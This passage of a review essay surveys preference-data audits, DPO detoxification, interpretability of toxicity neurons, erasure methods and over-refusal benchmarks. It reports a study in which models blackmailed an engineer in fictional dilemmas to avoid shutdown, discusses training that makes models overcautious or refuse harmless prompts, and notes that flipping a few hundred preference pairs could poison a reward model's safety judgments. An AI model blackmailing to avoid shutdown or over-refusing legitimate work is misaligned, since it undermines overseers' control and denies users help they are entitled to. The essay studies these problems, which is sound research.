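*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to using toxic–rewritten pairs. The researchers gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended a made-up app. The researchers then had it criticize its answer, following a written principle, and revise it. The revision called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it, whereas a ParaDetox worker would have had to keep the recommendation and make it politer.

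The researchers did this for 182,831 requests. Each request went through four rounds of criticism and revision, and each round used a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. In the first stage of training, a pretrained model learned to produce the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. This stage did not use the harmful first answers, so the model did not learn from the contrast between an answer and its revision.

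The second stage introduced pairwise comparisons. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a separate language model judged which better fitted one of the principles. A reward model learned from these judgments and from human comparisons of helpfulness, and its scores guided reinforcement learning. Because the same model wrote both answers, the writer's general style could not show which one was preferred.

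The judge gave probabilities, which Bai and colleagues found worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly accurate. If the judge gives each answer a 50% chance of being better, the training loss equals the average loss from picking the winner at random, and training moves the two answers' rewards closer together. Giving one answer a 100% chance would instead reward every feature that happened to distinguish it from the other.

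### What separates chosen answers from rejected ones

Several audits have examined Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of those that workers had chosen as the more harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse.

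*Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a similar problem. During data cleaning, 903 of the 2,307 pairs (39%) in one harmlessness set were removed as toxic, compared with fewer than 1% of the pairs in the main training set.

DPO can still learn from a pair in which both answers are bad. But Chehbouni and colleagues followed Rafailov and colleagues' advice to train first on the chosen answers alone. In that step, a model learns to imitate all the chosen answers, including the harmful and nonsensical ones.

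The chosen and rejected answers differ surprisingly little on average. *SEAL* (2024) gives the share of answers with various features across 160,800 pairs from the helpful and harmless data combined. The last column uses Curci and colleagues' formula to show how often that feature alone would identify the chosen answer:

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | 54% |
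| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | 54% |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% | 53% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | 52% |
| Discriminatory | 1.3% | 2.4% | 51% |
| Contains an insult | 0.4% | 1.1% | 50% |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% | 50% |

None of these features, including harmlessness, predicts the choice well. The table's harmlessness labels appear to be based on a looser standard than the one Chehbouni and colleagues used. The harmlessness comparisons make up about a quarter of the data, so if 43.7% of the chosen answers in them are harmful, at least 11% of all chosen answers should be harmful, but the table implies 5.8%.

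Offensive words are a much weaker cue here than in the parallel corpora. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) counts words from a list of offensive terms and finds 139 in chosen answers and 221 (61%) in rejected ones. In SynthDetoxM's Russian pairs, 99.7% of the listed toxic words are in the toxic halves. In two other preference datasets labelled by AI systems, the chosen answers contain more offensive words than the rejected ones, although such words are rare in both datasets.

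Length is not much of a cue either. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers in Anthropic's data average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. It also reports refusals in 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers. The table's figure is only 4.8%, so the two studies must define a refusal very differently, but in both, refusals are about equally common on the two sides.

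That equality may be misleading, because the data combines two tasks in which a refusal has opposite effects. Suppose the only refusals were three that workers rejected in 75 comparisons of helpfulness and three that they chose in 25 comparisons of harmlessness. Refusals would be equally common among chosen and rejected answers, but within each task a refusal would perfectly predict the outcome of any pair that contained one. A model is given the prompt as well as the answers, so it can learn that refusals win when a request sounds dangerous, and could then use stock refusal phrases as a shortcut.

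Names of groups can enter in the same way. Chehbouni and colleagues found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the prompts of the harmlessness data, while "American", "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness data. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so a word in it can't favour either answer by itself. But the model can use the word to infer whether the pair is a harmlessness or a helpfulness comparison, and so whether the more cautious answer is likely to be preferred. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with DPO on this data and concluded that the data can make models more overcautious about some demographic groups than others.

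### What reward models learn from the comparisons

Evidence from reward models supports the idea that the two tasks conflict. Bai and colleagues, who call them preference models, found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score at about chance, so these models must have learned features that mark the better answer in one task and the worse answer in the other. Willingness to answer is the obvious candidate. Reward models trained on both tasks learned to handle both, and larger ones did so more reliably.

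These reward models also generalized beyond their own data. In a separate collection of chatbot conversations, they scored answers that people had marked as harmful clearly lower than the others. On a set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they picked the better answer 86% of the time.

The reward models' worst mistakes involved honesty. One test item asks how US presidential elections work. The better answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the worse one gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent answer. People wrote both answers, but the training data contained only answers written by models, so the example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in practice. It does fit the audits, in which chosen answers were more often eloquent and coherent than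 rejected ones.

Researchers can't identify the features a reward model relies on from its test scores and mistakes alone, which is one reason they also look for these features inside the model.

### Preference and safety in clinical answers

Crowd workers might be poor judges of harm, but experts' preferences can also depend on things other than safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers to medical questions from 13 language models. The study concerns human preference in general, not toxicity. For 5,168 comparisons, the clinicians also rated both answers on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities, so the researchers could check each preference against the same person's safety ratings.

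The answer that clinicians preferred was rated more harmless than the other in 54.0% of comparisons, equally harmless in 42.0%, and less harmless in 4.0%. The clinicians therefore chose the safer answer about 93% of the time when the ratings differed, and chose for reasons other than harmlessness when the ratings were equal.

Elhassan and colleagues then measured how well features of the answers predict the choices, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Harmlessness and accuracy together scored 0.551, and length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. All the features combined scored 0.731, well below the sum of the two scores, so the two groups overlap considerably in what they predict. The researchers call the second group surface features, which is debatable for completeness, since an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. Refusals and advice to seek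 care had almost no predictive value, but they were rare.

The study's comparison of whole models is weaker evidence because some models were tested on harder cases than others. The most preferred model received failing harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up.

If a developer trained a model on these preferences, the pairs with equal safety ratings would still teach it to value clarity and completeness, because the clearer or more complete answer tends to win. That is good for a medical assistant in general, but it means a large share of the data contains little or no information about harmlessness.

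### Training on reasons

A preference label tells a model which answer is better but not why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether giving reasons makes training carry over to new situations. They used older Claude models and a test made of fictional dilemmas, in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. All the training was on examples of good behaviour, without rejected answers. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on the test after further training on different data:

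| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | — | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 29 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

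The second and third rows give the clearest evidence that reasons matter, because their situations and actions were of the same kind. The researchers got the reasoning by adding instructions when generating the answers, such as to act openly and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways. The reasoning was in the answer a user would see, not in a hidden train of thought.

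Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used at the time. This worked even worse than the selection behind the 15% figure, in which a language model only checked that the answer had taken the right action. They believe the reward model was unreliable in these situations. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training had used ordinary chats, while in the test the model acts on its own and uses tools.

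A low score on the test did not guarantee better behaviour elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in these audits, although in its training data the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. It beat a model trained on the 85-million-token set, whose answers apparently also contained ethical reasoning. Including reasons in the answers may therefore not be enough if all the examples resemble one test. It may also matter that the advice covered other kinds of situation.

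Training on documents also generalized. The researchers trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories describe the characters' reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might work equally well.

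### Pairs with explanations

These results make it plausible that explanations would help in preference pairs too, but don't establish it, because none of the models learned from comparisons. The simplest approach would be to include the reasons in the chosen answer. But if only the chosen answers give reasons, DPO can teach a model to sound thoughtful whether or not its reasons make sense. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues trained chatbots with Constitutional AI for too long, the chatbots added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful requests.

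Their other results are more encouraging. The chatbot trained on AI judgments almost never gave evasive answers and usually explained its objections. Crowd workers also rated it more harmless than a chatbot trained on human comparisons. But the workers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, and the two chatbots' training differed in several ways, so the higher ratings can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

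The model criticizes its answer before revising it, which gives a narrower test of whether explanations help. Large models wrote revisions that were not noticeably less harmless when asked to revise directly, without the criticism, and the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. This shows that a capable model can write a good revision without first explaining what was wrong. It doesn't show what a model would learn from the criticisms, because the researchers trained only on the revisions.

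Explanations can also improve the labels. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model answer fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules then turned the model's answers into a verdict. For example, refusing to answer a question on a harmless topic is unjustified, while refusing to give instructions on a sensitive one is justified. The verdicts determined which response was preferred, and anyone can check which rule produced each verdict.

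After DPO on 465 such pairs, a model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. The figure was 45.6% when the same language model labelled the pairs directly, without the rules. The rule-based method selected the pairs for both versions, so the comparison may favour it. The trained model never saw the reasons, which Lyu and Rahmani stored alongside the labels. The result therefore suggests that recorded reasons can lead to somewhat better labels, but it does not show that a model learns more from a pair that comes with an explanation.

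If both answers in a pair gave reasons, a model could not identify the better one by the presence of reasons alone. Suppose a user asks how to report a bribe. The better answer could explain why reporting it is legitimate and describe the steps, while the worse one refuses on the grounds that bribery is illegal. Both answers discuss bribery and ethics, and they differ mainly in whether the reason fits the request. The advice data of Kutasov and colleagues could supply similar pairs, because Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Training on the drafts left misbehaviour at 19%, compared with about 1% for the rewrites, so the differences between them evidently matter for training.

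## What changes inside the model

To find out which features a trained model relies on, some researchers examine the numbers it computes to produce each word. Much of this work builds on an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DPO on their pairs of Wikipedia continuations and compared the result with the original model. Toxic output fell by more than half, but the parts of the model that had produced it remained.

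### How a model arrives at the next word

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In GPT-2 medium, the version Lee and colleagues used, the list has 1,024 numbers, and each of the model's 24 layers adds to these numbers in turn. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the total with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives that token a higher logit, and so a higher probability.

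Part of each layer consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in this model. Each neuron has a list of input weights, $k_i$, and a list of output weights, $v_i$. If $x$ is the residual stream, the neurons in a layer change it to

$$x + \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x).$$

The activation $m_i$ depends on how closely the stream matches the neuron's input weights. The function $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. The neuron pushes the stream in the direction of its output weights, in proportion to its activation.

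Suppose the dot product of a neuron's output weights with the stored vector for "moron" is 2, and with the vector for "person" is 0. Ignoring later layers, an activation of 1.5 raises the logit of "moron" by 3, which multiplies its probability relative to "person" by about 20. An activation of 0.5 raises the logit by only 1, which multiplies the relative probability by about 2.7. Training can therefore make an insult much rarer by changing only the neuron's inputs and leaving its output weights as they were.

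A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of text. Lee and colleagues trained one on 561,808 Jigsaw comments, using the last layer's residual stream averaged over each comment. It classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights form a direction in the residual stream, and the probe rates a comment as more toxic when its averaged activations lie further along that direction.

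A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. One way is to copy the activations of certain neurons from a trained model into the original. If the original then behaves like the trained model, those neurons account for the effect of training.

### Seven neurons in GPT-2

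Lee and colleagues found neurons whose output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Subtracting the output direction of one of these neurons from the residual stream lowered average toxicity, as scored by Perspective, from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 openings chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. Subtracting the probe's own direction lowered it to 0.245.

They then trained the model with DPO, and it stopped improving after about 6,000 of their 24,576 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

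Training hardly changed the weights. For every part of the model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The neurons that promoted toxic words kept almost the same output weights, but they were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from their input weights. Most of the neurons in those earlier layers were inactive, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. DPO moved these neurons' output weights slightly in the direction opposite to the shift, and the negative activations reversed those changes, so each neuron added a small amount to the shift.

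To show that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues picked the seven of its 98,304 neurons that best matched the probe and multiplied their input weights by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before DPO. They concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass the neurons that produce toxic text, and suggested that this is why safety training is so easy to undo.

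Multiplying the input weights by ten also makes a neuron respond far more strongly whenever it is active. The experiment therefore shows that amplifying seven neurons is enough to make GPT-2 toxic, but not that DPO had reduced toxicity by making those neurons less active.

### An effect spread over half the neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation by swapping activations. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on the same pairs. In each original model, they then set the 256 neurons that best matched a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, the swap should have reproduced most of its effect. The table gives average toxicity on the same 1,199 openings, scored by Detoxify:

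| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 neurons swapped | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The neurons that Lee and colleagues identified account for at most a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Most of the reduction comes from small changes across the whole network. After training, between 52% and 58% of all neurons push the stream less towards the probe's direction than they did before, while the rest push it more that way.

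Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful majority of neurons into four groups, by whether their output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away. Swapping all four groups at once reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models.

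The method partly guarantees that last result, because the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from the probe's direction and none that moved towards it. The swap should therefore lower toxicity if that direction matters at all. The low figures for the 256 neurons are the stronger finding. They change the account of how DPO works but not the broader conclusion, since the weights again barely changed. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as thinly masked.

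### Swear words and the limits of a probe

The words that best match the probe's direction are nearly all obscenities for GPT-2 and Mistral, and a mix of obscenities and unrelated word fragments for Llama and Gemma. These matches may suggest that DPO taught the models to avoid swearing, but they are not conclusive.

First, the probes were trained on Jigsaw comments, in which abuse and swearing often occur together, so a probe that relied on swearing would do well even if the model also represented contempt separately. Second, comparing a direction with the vocabulary returns only words, and no single word expresses the claim that feminists can't be good mothers. If a direction did represent that kind of claim, the comparison would still produce a list of words, and the most abusive ones might well come first.

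The individual neurons promote more varied words than the probe does. Lee and colleagues found one that promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another that promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". A list of swear words would miss these words of contempt, so GPT-2 seems to group insults partly by meaning. But insulting a person with such words is still explicit toxicity.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence that wording matters. They made a direction from ten words by averaging the stored lists for five swear words and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They then changed the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering them for neurons that pointed towards the swear words and raising them for neurons that pointed away. Toxicity fell to 0.238 in GPT-2, 0.258 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and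 0.162 in Mistral, close to the scores after DPO. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones less well.

That direction was built without any sentences or examples of harmful messages, so a simple preference for friendly words over swear words is enough to produce a drop as large as DPO's on this test. DPO may have changed more than that, but the test can't detect it, because it uses openings chosen to provoke extremely toxic text and scores the results with a classifier.

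A lower toxicity score may reflect little change in meaning, as one of Lee and colleagues' examples shows. GPT-2 completed "So I'm starting to think she's full of" with a swear word. After DPO, the model chose "it", which is a polite form of the same accusation. In another example, the original model completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscene insult, while the trained model wrote "work" and then praised the person's work. The insult did disappear in that case, but perhaps only because a different word sent the sentence in another direction.

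The design of the pairs makes the results still harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic halves by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they later used to analyse the trained model. The two halves of each pair therefore differ along the probe's direction, so it isn't surprising that training moved the model away from that direction. Pairs from ParaDetox or APPDIA might change a model differently, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues trained on them.

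A model may also have more than one toxicity direction. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the direction rotates substantially from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where a neuron could point towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. If polite contempt has its own direction, a probe trained mostly on rude comments may miss it, and any analysis that measures change along that probe would then miss it too.

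Probes that detect malicious prompts, a related task, have this weakness. When *False Sense of Security* (2025) controlled for patterns of phrasing, these probes did poorly. They had mainly learned the typical structure and trigger words of harmful requests. A fairer toxicity probe would learn from texts like those in ToxiGen. Researchers could then check whether DPO on rude pairs also moves a model along that probe's direction.

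### Suppressing toxicity or removing it

Training might remove a capability or only suppress it, which is a separate question from whether the model learned about harm or wording. A model could lose the ability to swear and still write polite contempt, or it could learn to avoid all contempt in a way that a few extra training steps would undo.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the capability, using Lee and colleagues' pairs. Their method, REPO, adds a small classifier that reads the model's activations at each token, just before the model chooses the next word, and guesses whether they come from the toxic or the harmless continuation. The classifier learns to guess well while the model learns to make it fail. The model minimizes

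$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guess}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ measures how far its predictions on harmless text have moved from those of the original model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guess}}$ is the classifier's error, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The idea is that if toxic and harmless text produce the same activations at this point, the model must also predict the same next words, so it can't continue in a toxic vein.

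The researchers then tried to bring the toxicity back in several ways. They fine-tuned each model on ten toxic examples. They searched for text that, placed before a prompt, would make the model's activations resemble those of the original. They also worked out the average shift that training had caused in the activations and cancelled it. The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, again scored by Perspective:

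| Condition | GPT-2 medium, DPO | GPT-2 medium, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After training | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| Fine-tuned on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| With adversarial text added | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| With the training shift cancelled | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

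REPO was more robust to the adversarial text, which made the DPO version of GPT-2 more toxic than the original model. It was less successful against fine-tuning, where ten examples undid 29% of its improvement in GPT-2, compared with 46% of DPO's. When the researchers cancelled the training shift in GPT-2, the two methods ended up almost equal. At least in that model, part of REPO's effect was still a reversible shift, so "erasure" overstates the result.

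A classifier's failure to tell two sets of activations apart also doesn't prove that the difference is gone. In GPT-2 small, REPO lowered toxicity to 0.240 when the added classifier had one layer and to 0.191 when it had two. The one-layer classifier evidently missed something that the two-layer one could detect, and a larger one might detect more.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO's changes were concentrated at the toxic words, in the later layers, while DPO's were more spread out. When they gave the classifier averages over short stretches of text instead of single tokens, the changes spread out and the results got worse. This is consistent with a dataset whose toxic and non-toxic halves differ mainly in particular words. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a token's activations also reflect the words before it, and the study didn't test implicit toxicity.

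If the rewrites faithfully preserve a harmful claim, both texts in each pair contain it, so neither REPO nor DPO would train the model to stop making that claim.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead works on the training data, reducing toxicity with influence functions, which estimate how individual pieces of training data affect a model's behaviour. In a billion-parameter model, the average probability of toxic words in the inner layers never rose above 0.004. That looks more like removal than suppression, but the analysis covers only explicit toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* also suggests that the method works at least partly through a direction in the activations, as DPO does.

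### Using a probe to choose the pairs

Researchers can also use a probe to choose the better response in a pair. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Gemma-3-1B to generate five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. In one version, they used a text classifier to select the least toxic reply as the chosen response for DPO and the most toxic as the rejected one. In two other versions, they selected the replies from the model's activations, using either one probe or the average of ten.

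On 100 test comments, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11% after training with the text classifier, 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. Wehner and Fritz then trained new probes on each finished model to see whether they could still detect toxic replies. The new probes' AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.77 after training with the text classifier, 0.93 with one probe and 0.99 with ten. Training with probes therefore seems to have left toxicity easier to detect than training with the text classifier did, although Wehner and Fritz had worried that a model trained against a probe would learn to hide toxicity from it. They trained each version only once and describe the results as noisy.

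Toxicity can be highly readable from a model's activations even if training did more than mask it. A model that still produces occasional insults will probably have different activations when it does, and a model needs some internal representation of rudeness to recognize an insult from a user. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether training eliminated toxic processing or only toxic output.

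The probes are also unlikely to detect harm much better than the text classifier, because they were trained on its labels. If the classifier labels a courteous insult harmless, the probe learns to do the same, unless the model's activations for that insult happen to be close to those for ruder ones. There was no separate test on implicit toxicity. The ten probes, trained on different samples of the same data, pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Many directions can evidently separate toxic from harmless replies, which is another reason not to treat any one of them as the model's concept of toxicity.

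### Paraphrases of implicit hate

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these newer methods with results on mostly implicit toxicity. Its dataset, ParaTox, is built from texts in ToxiGen and in Implicit Hate, a collection of human-written posts that convey hate indirectly. The language model Vicuna-13B wrote one toxic paraphrase and one polite, non-toxic paraphrase of each text. The researchers removed empty, irrelevant and nonsensical paraphrases, but the two halves of a pair may still differ in meaning.

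Wang and colleagues' method changes the output of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 of them. The method ranks the heads by an estimate of the probability that a text would be toxic with a given signal from the head and non-toxic without it. While the model writes, the method adds a correction to the output of the highest-ranked heads, in the direction from the average activation on toxic texts to the average on non-toxic ones. The model's weights don't change.

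The table gives Detoxify scores for the models' continuations, before and after the correction:

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.250 → 0.183 | 0.299 → 0.214 | 0.475 → 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 → 0.139 | 0.228 → 0.155 | 0.387 → 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 → 0.121 | 0.236 → 0.194 | 0.310 → 0.248 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 → 0.152 | 0.283 → 0.145 | 0.456 → 0.381 |

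Toxicity fell by a larger proportion on the two implicit sets than on ParaDetox in seven of the eight comparisons. A correction that only discouraged swearing should have reduced toxicity more on ParaDetox. A correction calculated from the ToxiGen paraphrases lowered Llama's ParaDetox score to 0.363, the same as with ParaDetox's own pairs. Implicit and explicit toxicity may therefore share a direction in these heads. But Vicuna may have added rude words when it wrote the toxic paraphrases, in which case the ToxiGen pairs taught explicit toxicity as well.

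In the published examples, the correction changes the message of the model's text. Given an opening that says women should all be submissive to their husbands, Llama originally continued by calling this their natural role. With the correction, it called the idea outdated. Neither continuation contains a rude word. However, the researchers chose these examples, and a correction that made everything more agreeable would have the same effect. Testing the correction on harmless but critical remarks would show whether it does this.

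Detoxify may miss subtle toxicity, so two of the researchers also rated outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The average share they marked toxic fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, or about seven fewer toxic ratings out of 120 (two per output). This agrees with the automatic scores, but a difference this small is weak evidence.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the matching of toxic and non-toxic texts matters. A variant of their method builds the correction for each prompt from the most similar pairs and reached 0.173 on ToxiGen. When they shuffled the non-toxic halves among those pairs, toxicity rose to 0.248, almost back to the original 0.250. They take this as proof that the pairing is essential. But in the formula they give for the shuffled version, the correction is a plain average of differences, and shuffling doesn't alter it:

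$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\big(h^{\text{non-toxic}}_{\pi(i)} - h^{\text{toxic}}_i\big) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} h^{\text{non-toxic}}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} h^{\text{toxic}}_i$$

Here $h$ is a head's activation, $k$ is the number of pairs and $\pi$ is the shuffled order. The normal version gives more weight to closer matches, which could explain some of the difference but hardly a complete loss of the effect. The simpler method in the table also uses plain averages and still reached 0.183. In that method, the paraphrases probably help by making the toxic and non-toxic sets cover the same subjects, not by matching individual texts.

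The researchers also fine-tuned the selected heads, which lowered Llama's score on ToxiGen to 0.220 without any correction while it wrote. They describe this as permanently unlearning toxicity. But the training made the heads' activations better predictors of toxicity, and the activations for toxic and harmless texts were further apart afterwards. This isolates information about toxicity in a few places, which is nearly the opposite of what REPO attempts.

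### Safety features in reward models

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) also looked inside reward models trained on pairs of harmful and harmless answers. They trained two models, with one and three billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features, here 64 out of 16,384. Such features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

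To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compared how active each feature was in chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, based on the texts that activated them. The researchers used the 32 features with the top rating to score each pair. The score is high when the chosen answer shows more of the safe features and fewer of the unsafe ones than the rejected answer.

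The scores were useful for cleaning the data. When the researchers dropped the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores and retrained, accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Dropping a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Removing more pairs didn't help further, probably because some low-scoring pairs are rare but informative.

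Reversing labels had a much larger effect. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs, about 500, cut the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 89%. Swapping the answers in the same number of randomly chosen pairs did no harm. A small share of the pairs therefore strongly influences what the reward model learns about safety, and an attacker could use the same scores to find those pairs.

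These features are unlikely to detect only swearing, because the harm in PKU-SafeRLHF seldom comes from rude words. However, the paper's main results don't include a separate test on implicit toxicity, and the feature labels may also be misleading. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but by the paper's formula, that feature is more active in the chosen answers, which are supposed to be the safer ones. It may instead respond to answers that name a harm in order to object to it.

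GPT-4o's ratings were also used to discard features that separate chosen from rejected answers for reasons unrelated to safety. A reward model might have learned these features as shortcuts, so listing them with their strengths would help show how much the model depends on them.

Shi and colleagues also compared two ways of training the autoencoder. Dropping 4% of the pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy to 94.2% when they used activations from the last token of each sentence, and to 93.1% when they used activations from every token. They explain the difference by noting that safety often depends on a whole passage rather than single words. REPO, by contrast, worked better with a classifier applied to one token at a time. The methods and models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect these results if the harm in Lee and colleagues' pairs lies mostly in particular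 words and the harm in PKU-SafeRLHF mostly in what the answers say.

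## Tests that separate alarming wording from harmful intent

A probe trained on rude comments may respond only to rudeness, so what researchers find inside a model depends partly on the texts they used to look for it. Testing the model's behaviour avoids this problem, as long as the test varies the wording of a request separately from its intent. Two kinds of wording and two kinds of intent give four kinds of request:

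| | Harmful intent | Harmless intent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | How do I kill my neighbour's prize roses without getting caught? | How do I kill the weeds in my driveway? |
| Plain wording | How do I get my grandmother to sign over her house without reading the papers? | How do I help my grandmother sell her house? |

A model that judges only by wording refuses both questions about killing plants and answers both about the house, while a model that judges by intent refuses only the questions about the roses and the signature. The weeds and signature questions therefore show whether a model relies on wording, just as the sandwich comment and the polite insult do for toxic text. The other two questions are needed as controls, because a model that refuses everything handles the signature question correctly and a model that refuses nothing handles the weeds question correctly.

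Comparing refusal rates across all four cells gives an estimate of how much intent and wording each matter. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests like the one about roses, 25% of those like the one about weeds, 65% of those like the one about the signature and 1% of those like the one about selling the house. Changing only the intent shifts the refusal rate by 70 percentage points in the top row and 64 in the bottom row, an average of 67. Changing only the wording shifts it by 30 and 24 points, an average of 27. Both affect this model's refusals, but intent has the larger effect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested all four kinds of request and found the same pattern, in which harmful content and alarming words both raised the chance of a refusal but harmful content mattered more.

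### XSTest and its successors

Most benchmarks cover only part of the table. The best known is XSTest, which two of HateCheck's creators published with colleagues in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and, according to *PsychoSafe* (2026), 200 unsafe prompts built on the same templates. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. A model that answers the safe prompts and refuses their unsafe counterparts can't be relying on the alarming word alone. But XSTest covers only the top row of the table, so a model could score perfectly and still help with the grandmother's signature.

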